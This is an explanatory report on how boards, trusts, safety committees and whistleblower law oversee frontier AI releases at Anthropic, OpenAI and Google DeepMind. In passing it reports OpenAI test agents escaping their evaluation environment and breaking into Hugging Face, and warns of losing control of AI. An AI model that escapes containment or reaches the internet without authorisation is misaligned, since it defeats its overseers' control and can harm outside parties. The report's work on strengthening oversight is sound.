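| --- | --- | --- |
| All seven seats filled | Passes 4–3, so the release stops | Fails 3–4, so the release waits |
| One trust-elected seat empty, no tie-break | Fails 3–3, so the release goes ahead | Fails 3–3, so the release waits |
| One trust-elected seat empty, chief executive breaks ties | Fails, so the release goes ahead | Passes, but the trust must also approve |

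When a seat is empty, the chief executive wins an ordinary dispute over a release whether or not he still has the tie-break. The tie-break matters only when the board must give its approval, and even then the trust can withhold its own approval. A director who misses the meeting or withdraws because of a conflict of interest affects the count in the same way as an empty seat.

Even on a full board, the trust has less control than four seats would normally give it because, according to Zinner, one of them requires an additional approval. If someone outside the trust gives that approval, the trust can fill only three seats on its own, and the outside party can keep the fourth empty. A cautious board would settle who gives the approval before a vacancy arises.

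The table also assumes that the trust's directors all vote the same way. The trustees can't order them to, because directors owe their duties to the company and not to whoever elected them. Hastings and Narasimhan have both led large commercial companies, and either could sincerely find the argument for a launch persuasive. If just one of the four directors is persuaded and votes for the launch, the motion to stop it fails 3–4. The trust can remove the directors it elects, but a launch planned for next week may happen before the trust finds a replacement.

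The trustees can control much of this risk by keeping a list of candidates who have already agreed to serve, which lets them fill a seat in days rather than months.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's power to elect directors also depends on how easily others can take it away. In Anthropic's original design, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, described this as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees".

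Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries, reports two ways to change the trust under an earlier charter. One required support from 75% of the founders' voting stock, and the other from 85% of all voting power. These figures applied from about November 2025 and deserve some caution. If they are right, stockholders with just over 15% of the votes could have stopped outside investors from using the 85% route.

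By October 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found nothing in it that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter also referred to a voting agreement, also unpublished, that might restrict whom the trust could appoint.

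Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust now that the company is listed. The employees probably vote through Class E shares. Popular AI says these shares carry votes on "specified protections", and Business Standard reported before the listing that employees would have a tie-breaking vote on some issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders cannot overrule the trust alone, and outside investors would need the founders' support to do so.

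The new arrangement could be much easier to use than the 85% route. Getting 85% of the votes means persuading nearly every large investor, and investors have different interests and may take weeks to answer. The founders and employees work at the same company and talk every day. Most employees also own shares, so they would gain from a successful launch.

The employees could also be the trust's best protection. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and the safety advisers are employees too. To remove a trust that had backed the advisers, the founders would have to win over the advisers' colleagues. The percentage of staff who must agree would matter a great deal. A bare majority might follow a popular chief executive, whereas a three-quarters requirement would let a committed minority protect the trust.

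Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share disappearing or passing to someone who does not support the company's mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. But those provisions only require directors to balance the public benefit against other interests, so a new holder could elect directors who weigh them very differently.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its overlapping boards

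OpenAI's nonprofit has the sole right to appoint and remove the directors of the PBC it controls, through special shares called Class N. Outside investors own most of the PBC but elect none of its directors. Anthropic also has shares called Class N, but those have almost no votes.

The nonprofit has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. It chooses the whole board rather than four of seven directors, and it doesn't have to contend with a founders' share. The nonprofit's directors also choose their own successors.

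In practice, the overlap between the two boards weakens the nonprofit's power to replace the PBC's directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the only nonprofit director without a seat on the PBC's board. If the PBC's board released a model after a serious warning, and the nonprofit's board had to decide whether to replace the directors responsible, most of the people voting would be judging their own conduct.

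An advantage of the overlap is that the nonprofit's directors know what the PBC's board heard and why it acted. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the board but depend on others to tell them what happened. A nonprofit could get some of both benefits by giving most of its seats to people who are not on the company's board and letting them see the board's papers.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led an alignment team at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board. Christiano can question technical arguments that most directors would have to accept on trust, but has only one vote on who directs the PBC, and removing a PBC director takes a majority of the nonprofit's board. The appointment will probably improve the board's discussions more than it changes who controls the board.

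### The dispute over investor overrides

The trust and the nonprofit are both what the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call mission guardians, meaning people who can control a company for the sake of its mission without having paid for that control. Their 2026 paper, described in Fortune, treats such guardians as a danger to investors. Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, but they do not claim that this resolves the conflict between mission and profit.

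Their cautionary example is the independent board that Unilever accepted at Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories, and several American states responded by selling their investments in Unilever. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who continued to sell the ice cream in the territories. Unilever's stockholders bore the cost of a dispute over a boycott that never took full effect.

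An AI developer's guardians could make a similar mistake. If they delay a model over a risk that turns out to be trivial, the company may lose customers and engineers to a less careful rival, while the guardians lose no money themselves. Guardians who choose their own successors could keep repeating the error. An override lets investors overrule them, and having that power may make investors more willing to fund the company.

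The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the trust might have no real power if stockholders could rewrite it without the trustees' consent. When the essay appeared, Anthropic had not disclosed how large a majority they would need to do so. The essay also noted a clause that let certain long-standing groups of stockholders enforce the trust agreement.

Investors' power to override the trust can weaken it even if they never use that power. Trustees may avoid an unpopular decision if they expect investors to abolish the trust over it. To outsiders, they would look the same as trustees who had never found a reason to object, so outsiders can learn little about the trust's independence from a lack of objections.

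The trust's power is still useful even if investors can take it away. Disputes over a release are usually about a few weeks or months of extra testing. If dissolving the trust requires 85% of investors' votes and a long notice period, the trust's directors can hold back a model well before investors could dissolve it. The trust's members could also resign publicly and explain why. The investors' power to dissolve the trust would weaken it most in a long conflict, such as one over whether to stop building more capable models altogether.

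Fried and Reiter wrote before the listing, and their case for Anthropic's structure relied on the investors' power to end the trust. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, that power now belongs mainly to the founders and employees. Outside investors have lost much of the protection that Fried and Reiter valued, but the trust may be no safer. Founders who run the company are more likely than outside investors to disagree with the safety advisers, and they can organise a vote faster.

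A fixed waiting period would help with both concerns. If overruling the trust took six months and required a public explanation, investors would not be stuck forever with reckless or incompetent trustees, but the founders could not use the override to keep a launch on schedule.

OpenAI's investors cannot vote to end the nonprofit's control, but the reversal of Altman's firing in 2023 suggests they may not need to. The restructuring agreements with the attorneys general could also be renegotiated. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list its shares at a good price, one observer quoted in Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask to modify the agreements.

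## Setting up safety advisers and a board safety committee

A majority of directors can stop a release only if they learn about a safety problem before the launch. The people who find such problems usually work for the chief executive, who may disagree with them. The board therefore has to decide in advance how staff warnings will reach the directors and whether to hold the release in the meantime.

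### How a recommendation travels at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability makes a known way to cause such harm significantly easier, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could create a new way to cause such harm, so it needs safeguards during development.

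After the Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides and accepts whatever risk remains. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand more information, and the board can reverse the decision.

The SAG has more control over the evidence than over the outcome. It approves the threat models (descriptions of how a model could lead to severe harm), decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case, and can ask outside experts for an opinion. But it can't delay a launch by taking its time, because OpenAI's leadership may decide without it.

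Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. Short terms bring in fresh views, but a member who wants to stay depends on the goodwill of the person whose launches the group reviews. The chair makes any final decision for the group, so a recommendation to release could reach the chief executive with no sign that half the members disagreed.

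OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, so a chief executive who overrules the group has to expect colleagues to find out. However, the framework doesn't specifically require anyone to tell the SSC if that happens.

The staff responsible for the recommendations changed in the summer of 2026. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over from the departing head of safety. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI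 preparedness team*, that the research leaders for each kind of risk all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

According to both accounts, different people are in charge of biological and cyber risks. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks together. If that is right, the SAG matters more than before, because its members see the reports on every kind of risk.

### OpenAI's second framework

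OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy from May 2026, to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. The campaign Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI faces penalties under the California law if it breaks the newer policy, so the campaign doubts how seriously the company takes commitments that appear only in the older one.

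| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| A model reaches the highest level of danger | Development stops until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | No automatic stop, but no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
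| Role of the SAG | Judges capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation | Its recommendations inform the written justification for accepting the risk |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will use it if a model warrants it and a suitable tester is available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered if they are a substantial advance | Covered in some cases |
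| Role of the SSC | Reviews decisions and can require information | Oversees material updates to the policy |

The newer policy is broader in some ways, because it covers much smaller disasters and adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference, to the list of dangers. The difference on outside testing is also smaller than the campaign suggests, because OpenAI's older promise already had conditions.

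OpenAI's newer policy does not name who approves a model, which is the most important omission for a board. Under the policy a model "may be approved", but readers have to look in an appendix of the Preparedness Framework to find out who approves it. The policy also leaves out the SSC's power to halt a release.

The older framework is out of date. When Not For Private Gain reviewed it in September 2026, OpenAI had not revised it since April 2025, six months before the company restructured. Under the framework, the SSC reviews decisions and the board reverses them, whereas the agreement with California gives the SSC its own power to halt a release. The agreement should prevail because it is more recent and OpenAI made it with a public official. But an executive who consulted the framework during a dispute would get the wrong answer about the SSC's power.

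OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach that level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was by then rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, and Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising safeguards because the new standards were not ready.

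Safeguards improvised without a written standard can be good, but the SAG has less basis for disputing an executive's claim that they are sufficient. A board committee can prevent this by asking, while the models are still well below the next level, whether the standard for that level exists.

### The Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI's board formed the SSC in May 2024, the committee had much less power than it has now and could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its original members were four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's technical leaders, including the heads of teams whose work it would review. By November 2025, Altman had left the committee, and its three members besides Kolter, including the retired general Paul Nakasone, also sat on the company's board, according to Fortune (2025).

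Paragraphs 9 to 11 of the California Attorney General's memorandum allow the committee to require safeguards as well as halt a release. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must also give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The memorandum does not explain how an approval right, under which a model waits until the committee agrees, fits with a power to halt, under which the committee must act to stop a release. In Musk v. Altman, Kolter testified that requests for more data before the committee's "final review" had delayed some models. This suggests that OpenAI treats the power as a right of approval for at least some releases.

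The committee's authority comes from an unpublished resolution that OpenAI's nonprofit board passed in September 2024. Kolter told reporters in 2025 that the restructuring agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements also made those powers harder to reduce quietly, because the nonprofit must give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change, though it doesn't need the Attorney General's consent.

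Paragraph 10 requires the SSC's chair to be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. The chair can observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever that board regularly receives, plus anything else it gets about AI safety and security. But if executives keep a problem from the company's directors, the chair won't learn of it through paragraph 10 either. The SSC can demand reports from management, but it has to know what to ask for. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC had heard about the failures to contain the agents that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

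The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, says that Christiano joined the SSC in September 2026 and is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that humans will irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. A committee benefits from a member willing to write this about the company on the day of joining.

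The appointment probably also meets the requirement in paragraph 14 of the memorandum that a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. It may not, because the paragraph refers to a "current" director, which, read strictly, means someone already on the board in October 2025.

All the members have other work. Christiano, for example, remains an adviser at a US government centre that tests AI models, where he has to stay out of model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

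The committee's apparent lack of its own staff is the most serious weakness in its design. A part-time director can read a summary and ask good questions, but cannot rerun an evaluation or spend two days finding out why a worrying result disappeared between drafts. If the committee borrows the company's staff for this, they will be checking work that their own managers have approved. The committee may have help that hasn't been made public, and Kolter's testimony shows that it has sometimes delayed a model anyway, but to do that it has to know where to look for problems.

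OpenAI's nonprofit could fix this without anyone's permission. Under paragraph 13, the company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Three or four analysts with access to the raw test results would cost very little compared with the nonprofit's stake in the company. They should work for the nonprofit, so that the company's executives can't promote or dismiss them.

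### Anthropic's officer and Google DeepMind's councils

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive decides jointly with the company's main safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer can therefore force a discussion by refusing to agree, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can proceed despite the SAG's objection.

The 2025 version of the policy also made the officer responsible for overseeing its implementation, handling reports that the company had broken it, and promptly telling the board about any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophe. Management needed the board's approval to change the policy and had to consult the trust. At OpenAI, by contrast, changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the SAG to the chief executive, like any other recommendation.

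In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is hard to ignore or dismiss, and Kaplan knows the technology. But like the other founders, he has a very large financial interest in the company. A hired officer without shares would be more independent but much easier to overrule.

The clearest role for Anthropic's board and trust is to decide whether to approve a risk report that relies on the danger other developers already create. Requiring their approval is sensible here because the argument is tempting and the people making it are competing with those developers. OpenAI's framework allows a similar argument. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces it,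 and that OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. The framework does not specifically require the board to approve the change.

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its 2025 safety framework named several bodies that could review the response to a dangerous capability, including an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the company's chief operating officer. Alphabet's ordinary board sits above them.

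Members of councils like these understand the models, and they can get researchers to change one months before its release, when changes are still easy to make. But they are senior colleagues of the people who want to launch. If the councils and the chief executive agree to accept a risk, the framework gives no one outside management a vote. Alphabet's directors could change this with a resolution that requires the councils to report serious disagreements to one of the board's existing committees.

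*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists accountability among the features that developers' policies share. The term covers quite different arrangements. All three companies have internal oversight, but only OpenAI has given a committee of its nonprofit parent the power to stop a release.

### Evidence from bank risk officers

AI developers haven't used these arrangements long enough for anyone to compare their results. Banks offer the closest large body of evidence, because many have a chief risk officer whose job is to question profitable business.

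Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored about seventy of the largest listed American banking groups on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people, or was paid a lot relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the directors' risk committee had financial experience and met often. Banks that scored well before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

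Who the officer reports to also seems to matter. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared American banks' results in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and returns on equity than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard signs of good governance, such as a more independent board, were mostly unrelated to results or associated with worse ones. Independent directors may be of limited use if all their information about the company comes from management.

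Neither study shows that the risk officer caused the difference. A cautious chief executive may both lend carefully and appoint a strong risk officer, so copying the job description might achieve little. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, studied 157 large American banks and found that banks used more new and complex derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. They suggest that managers on the trading desks policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk. An AI developer's product teams could react to a safety group in the same way.

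The comparison with AI is even weaker when it comes to the kind of harm involved. Bad loans eventually cost the bank's own stockholders money, so a good risk officer protects them too. A safety adviser mainly protects outsiders, and a developer with an excellent adviser might earn less than its rivals for years. Banks also have decades of data on defaults, while safety advisers often warn about something that has never happened. The studies give moderate support for making advisers senior, well paid and able to report directly to the board. They don't show how much this would reduce risk at an AI developer, and they don't cover giving advisers a veto.

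### The advisers' powers and protections

If safety advisers had a veto, management couldn't ignore their objections. But the main conflict would then be over who gets appointed, because a chief executive who can't overrule an adviser has a strong incentive to choose an agreeable one. The chief executive could also blame the adviser for a late or bad launch. If advisers can only give advice, responsibility stays clear, but their objections may have no effect.

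A suspensive objection would avoid most of these problems. If the SAG opposed a release, the chief executive could still overrule it, but the launch would have to wait until the board's safety committee had heard both sides. The committee would need a deadline of perhaps ten days, after which the release would stay on hold unless the committee had voted to proceed. Advisers could then delay a release without having to win the argument alone, and directors would make the final decision.

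The Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officers of the largest American banks to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, which is a reasonable model for safety advisers. An adviser who reports only to the chief executive hears about plans early and can influence them, but depends on one person to pass bad news to the board. Reporting only to the board makes the adviser more independent, but engineers may then treat the adviser as an inspector and stop sharing unfinished work. With two reporting lines, the chief executive can manage the adviser's daily work while the committee receives the adviser's reports unedited and at the same time as the chief executive.

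A direct line to the board is of little use if the chief executive can fire an adviser for using it. The committee should therefore have to agree before the company appoints or dismisses the head of safety or the chair of a group like the SAG, and it should set their pay. A bonus that depends on revenue or launch dates would reward them for not objecting to a release. Shares are a harder problem because a successful launch raises their value, but an adviser without any would be paid much less than colleagues. The committee could provide more of the pay in cash and make the shares available only after several years, when the effects of a bad release might be apparent.

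The same protection can't cover every safety employee, because managers need to be able to deal with poor work and leaks. But the committee should at least be told before a safety employee is dismissed. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed their protest to the SSC, the SAG and another advisory council, and wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This is the researchers' account, and it is disputed. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the remaining staff would have found that easier to believe if the committee had reviewed the dismissals first.

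Private meetings between safety advisers and directors take little effort and are hard to object to. The New York Stock Exchange already requires audit committees to meet periodically with internal auditors, separately from management. A safety committee could meet its advisers alone every quarter and before each major release. These meetings should happen even when no one has a complaint, so that asking for one doesn't look like an accusation. Directors could ask each adviser which result worries them most and whether anyone has asked them to soften a report. Regular contact also helps directors judge how seriously to take a particular adviser's alarm.

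The last choice is which disagreements must reach the directors even if nobody wants to send them. At a minimum, the chief executive should have to tell the committee when they:

- overrule the safety group, or decide without it
- shorten or skip a planned test
- lower a safeguard because of what a rival has done
- restart work after a model has escaped its test environment

A serious split among the advisers should also go to the committee, with the minority's reasons in writing. A rule like the fourth might have put the question before directors when OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, but only if staff had recognised what they were seeing. That is a reason to define the trigger by a visible event, such as unauthorised internet access, rather than by someone's opinion of how serious it is.

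If the list of triggers is too long, the committee will receive too many referrals. Part-time directors who get forty a month will skim them, and managers will learn to hide the important one among the rest. The committee should review the list every year and drop the triggers that never produce anything worth discussing.

### A committee required by law

All of these arrangements are voluntary or, at OpenAI, the result of negotiations over a restructuring. Fan and Nguyen proposed in 2025 that the law should require AI companies to have a safety committee on the board. American law already requires some companies to have other board committees. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, listed American companies have needed an independent audit committee that can hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large banks to have a risk committee with at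 least one expert in managing risk.

A legal duty to have a safety committee would apply even to developers whose controlling stockholders don't want one, and it would stop a company from abolishing the committee when it became inconvenient. It would also protect a cautious board from the complaint that its rivals don't have to have one. These are good arguments, particularly for companies like Meta and SpaceX, where one person's votes could otherwise decide whether the committee exists.

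But a committee can still fail. Enron's audit committee, chaired by a professor of accounting, did not stop the fraud that destroyed the company in 2001. At Meta, Zuckerberg would still have enough votes to choose the committee's members. The bank studies also give little reason to expect much from a formally independent body that depends on management for information. OpenAI's SSC has stronger powers than most laws would be likely to grant, but it still has no staff that outsiders can identify.

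A law would therefore have to do much more than require a committee. It should guarantee the committee its own budget and staff, direct access to safety advisers and raw test results, and the power to delay a release. It should also require the company to tell a regulator when it removes a member or overrules the advisers. Expertise is harder to require by law, because few people both understand frontier models well and have no financial tie to a developer. A strict independence test could leave the committee with members who can't understand the evidence.

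A company could avoid a state law requiring a board safety committee by reincorporating in another state, because the law of the state of incorporation normally governs a company's board. Reincorporating can be easy, as it was when SpaceX moved from one state to another. A federal law or a stock exchange rule would be harder to avoid, although an exchange rule wouldn't cover developers that haven't listed their shares. The requirement should also depend on the capability of a company's models, since a start-up that adapts someone else's model for dentists doesn't need a committee on catastrophic risk.

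With those conditions, Fan and Nguyen's idea is worth adopting. Requiring only that a committee exist would do little to improve oversight, and it could do some harm if executives and legislators then assumed that someone was watching the models.

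## Getting a safety concern to the board

Many safety concerns never become a formal recommendation. An engineer might notice that nobody is watching a test, or a contractor might see a result that doesn't match the written report. Whether the directors hear about these concerns depends on several people in between.

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article, reports that the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The executives who had the power to act on the warning were also responsible for the launch date.

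### What California law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main rules on internal reporting are in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code (as published by FindLaw). A developer of the largest models may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause for the belief, even if it turns out to be wrong.

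The terms "covered employee" and "catastrophic risk" are both narrow. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. Under the definitions FindLaw reproduces, a catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The harm must also come from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

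Someone in the position of the two OpenAI employees would have had to argue that weak monitoring could let a model escape, and that the escape could cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The first claim turned out to be right, but the second would have been very hard to show in advance.

LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, finds it unclear how many people the law covers. A broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only the few who handle catastrophic risks. Neither reading covers contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models and look for faults. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy, who had supported an early draft of the law, told San Francisco Public Press that legislators had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people and certain threats (*California's new AI safety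 law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*).

Other employees have some protection too, because an older California law covers anyone who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 created several new violations. A large developer violates SB 53 if it makes a materially false statement about its catastrophic risks or fails to follow its published safety framework. An employee who can say "we skipped a test that our framework requires" therefore has a stronger claim to protection than one who says the model seems dangerous. At OpenAI, it may matter which framework contains the requirement, because the company wrote only the newer one to comply with SB 53.

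| What an employee reports | To whom | Does California law protect the report? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A danger that meets the catastrophic threshold | A superior, a covered colleague who can investigate, the state Attorney General or a federal authority | Yes, for covered employees |
| A breach of SB 53 | A superior, a colleague who can investigate or a government agency | Yes, for any employee |
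| A serious danger below the threshold that breaks no law | Anyone | No |
| Any of these | The press or an outside safety group | Not explicitly |

The protections are strong for employees who qualify. If the company fires someone who made a protected report, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway. A judge can also block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so.

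### The anonymous channel and the quarterly report

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees a way to report such concerns anonymously. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

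For a board, the quarterly requirement is the most useful part of SB 53, because management can't lawfully keep these reports from the directors for more than three months. But a company could release a model and replace it in that time, so a board should ask to see any report about an upcoming release or ongoing test within a day or two.

Directors should also ask for the reports themselves. The statute requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses", so a slide that counts the reports received and closed probably doesn't meet the requirement. A summary is convenient when there are fifty reports, but the executives concerned should not write it.

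Officers, including those whose launch the employee wants to delay, receive the reports at the same time as directors. The law makes an exception only for an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. It doesn't apply when an employee merely thinks the chief executive has made a bad decision, so the chief executive will see that report. A frightened employee might be tempted to turn a disagreement into an accusation, which would make the dispute worse. A board can avoid this by letting employees ask for a report to go to directors first.

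### Five steps from a worry to a regulator

An employee with a concern should start by writing down the claim, the evidence for it, how confident they are and what should happen next. Anyone who disagrees then has to explain which part is wrong. For example, an engineer who thinks that test agents can reach the open internet could write that the network logs for a particular evaluation have been missing since Monday, that an agent could probably get out without anyone noticing, and that the evaluation should stop until the logs work. This is more useful than "We don't take security seriously", which gives a busy reader nothing to check.

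The engineer should keep the note on the company's systems and record in it where the evidence is, because sending files to a private account could give the company a legitimate reason to fire them. The note gives no legal protection until someone receives it, but its date may later show that the concern came before any complaint about the engineer's conduct.

The line manager is usually the next person to tell. California law protects a qualifying report to someone with authority over the employee, so the engineer doesn't have to go to a government agency to be protected. But the manager may, without lying, pass on the concern in milder words. "Probably" becomes "possibly", the request to stop the test becomes a plan to look into the logs, and the director of research hears that the team is improving its monitoring. The engineer should ask the manager to forward the original note, add any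 comments separately and answer by a particular date, or within hours if the test is already running.

If the manager refuses or doesn't answer, the engineer can go to the compliance department or use the anonymous channel. Compliance staff know how to investigate harassment or expense fraud, but they may be unable to judge an evaluation of an AI model. They may ask the research leaders for a technical opinion, which returns the concern to the people who rejected it. A board can prevent this by giving compliance its own technical adviser.

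An anonymous reporter may still be easy to identify, because only four people might know that the logs are missing. LawAI thinks companies could probably identify many reporters, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. LawAI also points out that employees can use the anonymous channel if they act in good faith, but they need reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company retaliates.

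The fourth step is to write to a named director. SB 53 doesn't list directors among the people who can receive a protected report. A court would probably accept that a director of the company has authority over its employees, but this is less certain for the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, who sits only on the nonprofit's board. A concern can also fail to reach the rest of the board if the director forwards it to the chief executive for comment with the sender's name still on it.

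Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shared a memo about weak security with members of the board. He says OpenAI later told him that the memo was why he received "a firing and not a warning". *OpenAI #8* (a 2024 commentary by Mowshowitz) discusses his account, which OpenAI has disputed. Even if his account is wrong, employees who have heard it will hesitate to write to a director unless the board has invited them to. The invitation should give a director's name and a private address, and promise that the director will answer within two days and will not tell management who wrote.

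As a last step, covered employees can report a catastrophic risk to a federal authority or to California's Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline. LawAI warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and that the law doesn't require these outside channels to keep a report confidential. An agency without AI specialists may also take months to understand the problem. Reporting to a regulator is a poor way to stop a launch planned for next week, but the regulator is outside the company's chain of command and can keep a record that management can't edit.

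The law doesn't require anyone to take these steps in order. An employee who thinks people are in immediate danger, or whose manager is the problem, can go straight to the Attorney General. Boards should tell employees this, because someone who wrongly believes they must use internal channels first may wait too long.

### What the developers promise

OpenAI opened its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024. According to OpenAI's page on the line, the compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some issues may go to the board's Audit Committee. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbids staff from trying to identify anyone who used the line anonymously, which is more than SB 53 requires.

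OpenAI's 2024 policy separated reports of misconduct from concerns about business or policy decisions. This is sensible for most companies, but the hardest safety disputes are about decisions. An executive who accepts a risk that the safety team would not accept may have broken no rule. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised in January, puts AI safety concerns in a separate category. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called the revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers.

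Under its revised policy, OpenAI tells contractors to take concerns to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. Most concerns about a model would involve OpenAI employees, so the employer-first rule should rarely apply. But a contractor who is unsure whether it applies might report the concern to an employer that wants OpenAI to renew its contract.

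Anthropic's published reporting policy is narrower. According to AIWI, it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. Employees can report anonymously through an outside platform, and research partners and evaluation organisations seem to be able to use it too. This wider access is an advantage over SB 53, which leaves out contractors. But a danger that the Responsible Scaling Policy's drafters didn't foresee may not breach it, and so may not be covered by the reporting policy.

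Google pointed to its public code of conduct and several internal policies in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of developers, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*. A general code can protect people who report fraud or harassment, but it does little to help a researcher find out which director would understand a test result.

Safety concerns usually go to a board's audit committee because it already handles complaints about accounting. At OpenAI, however, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so any serious concern about a model should go directly to that committee, with a copy to the Audit Committee if it also alleges misconduct.

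### Protection outside California

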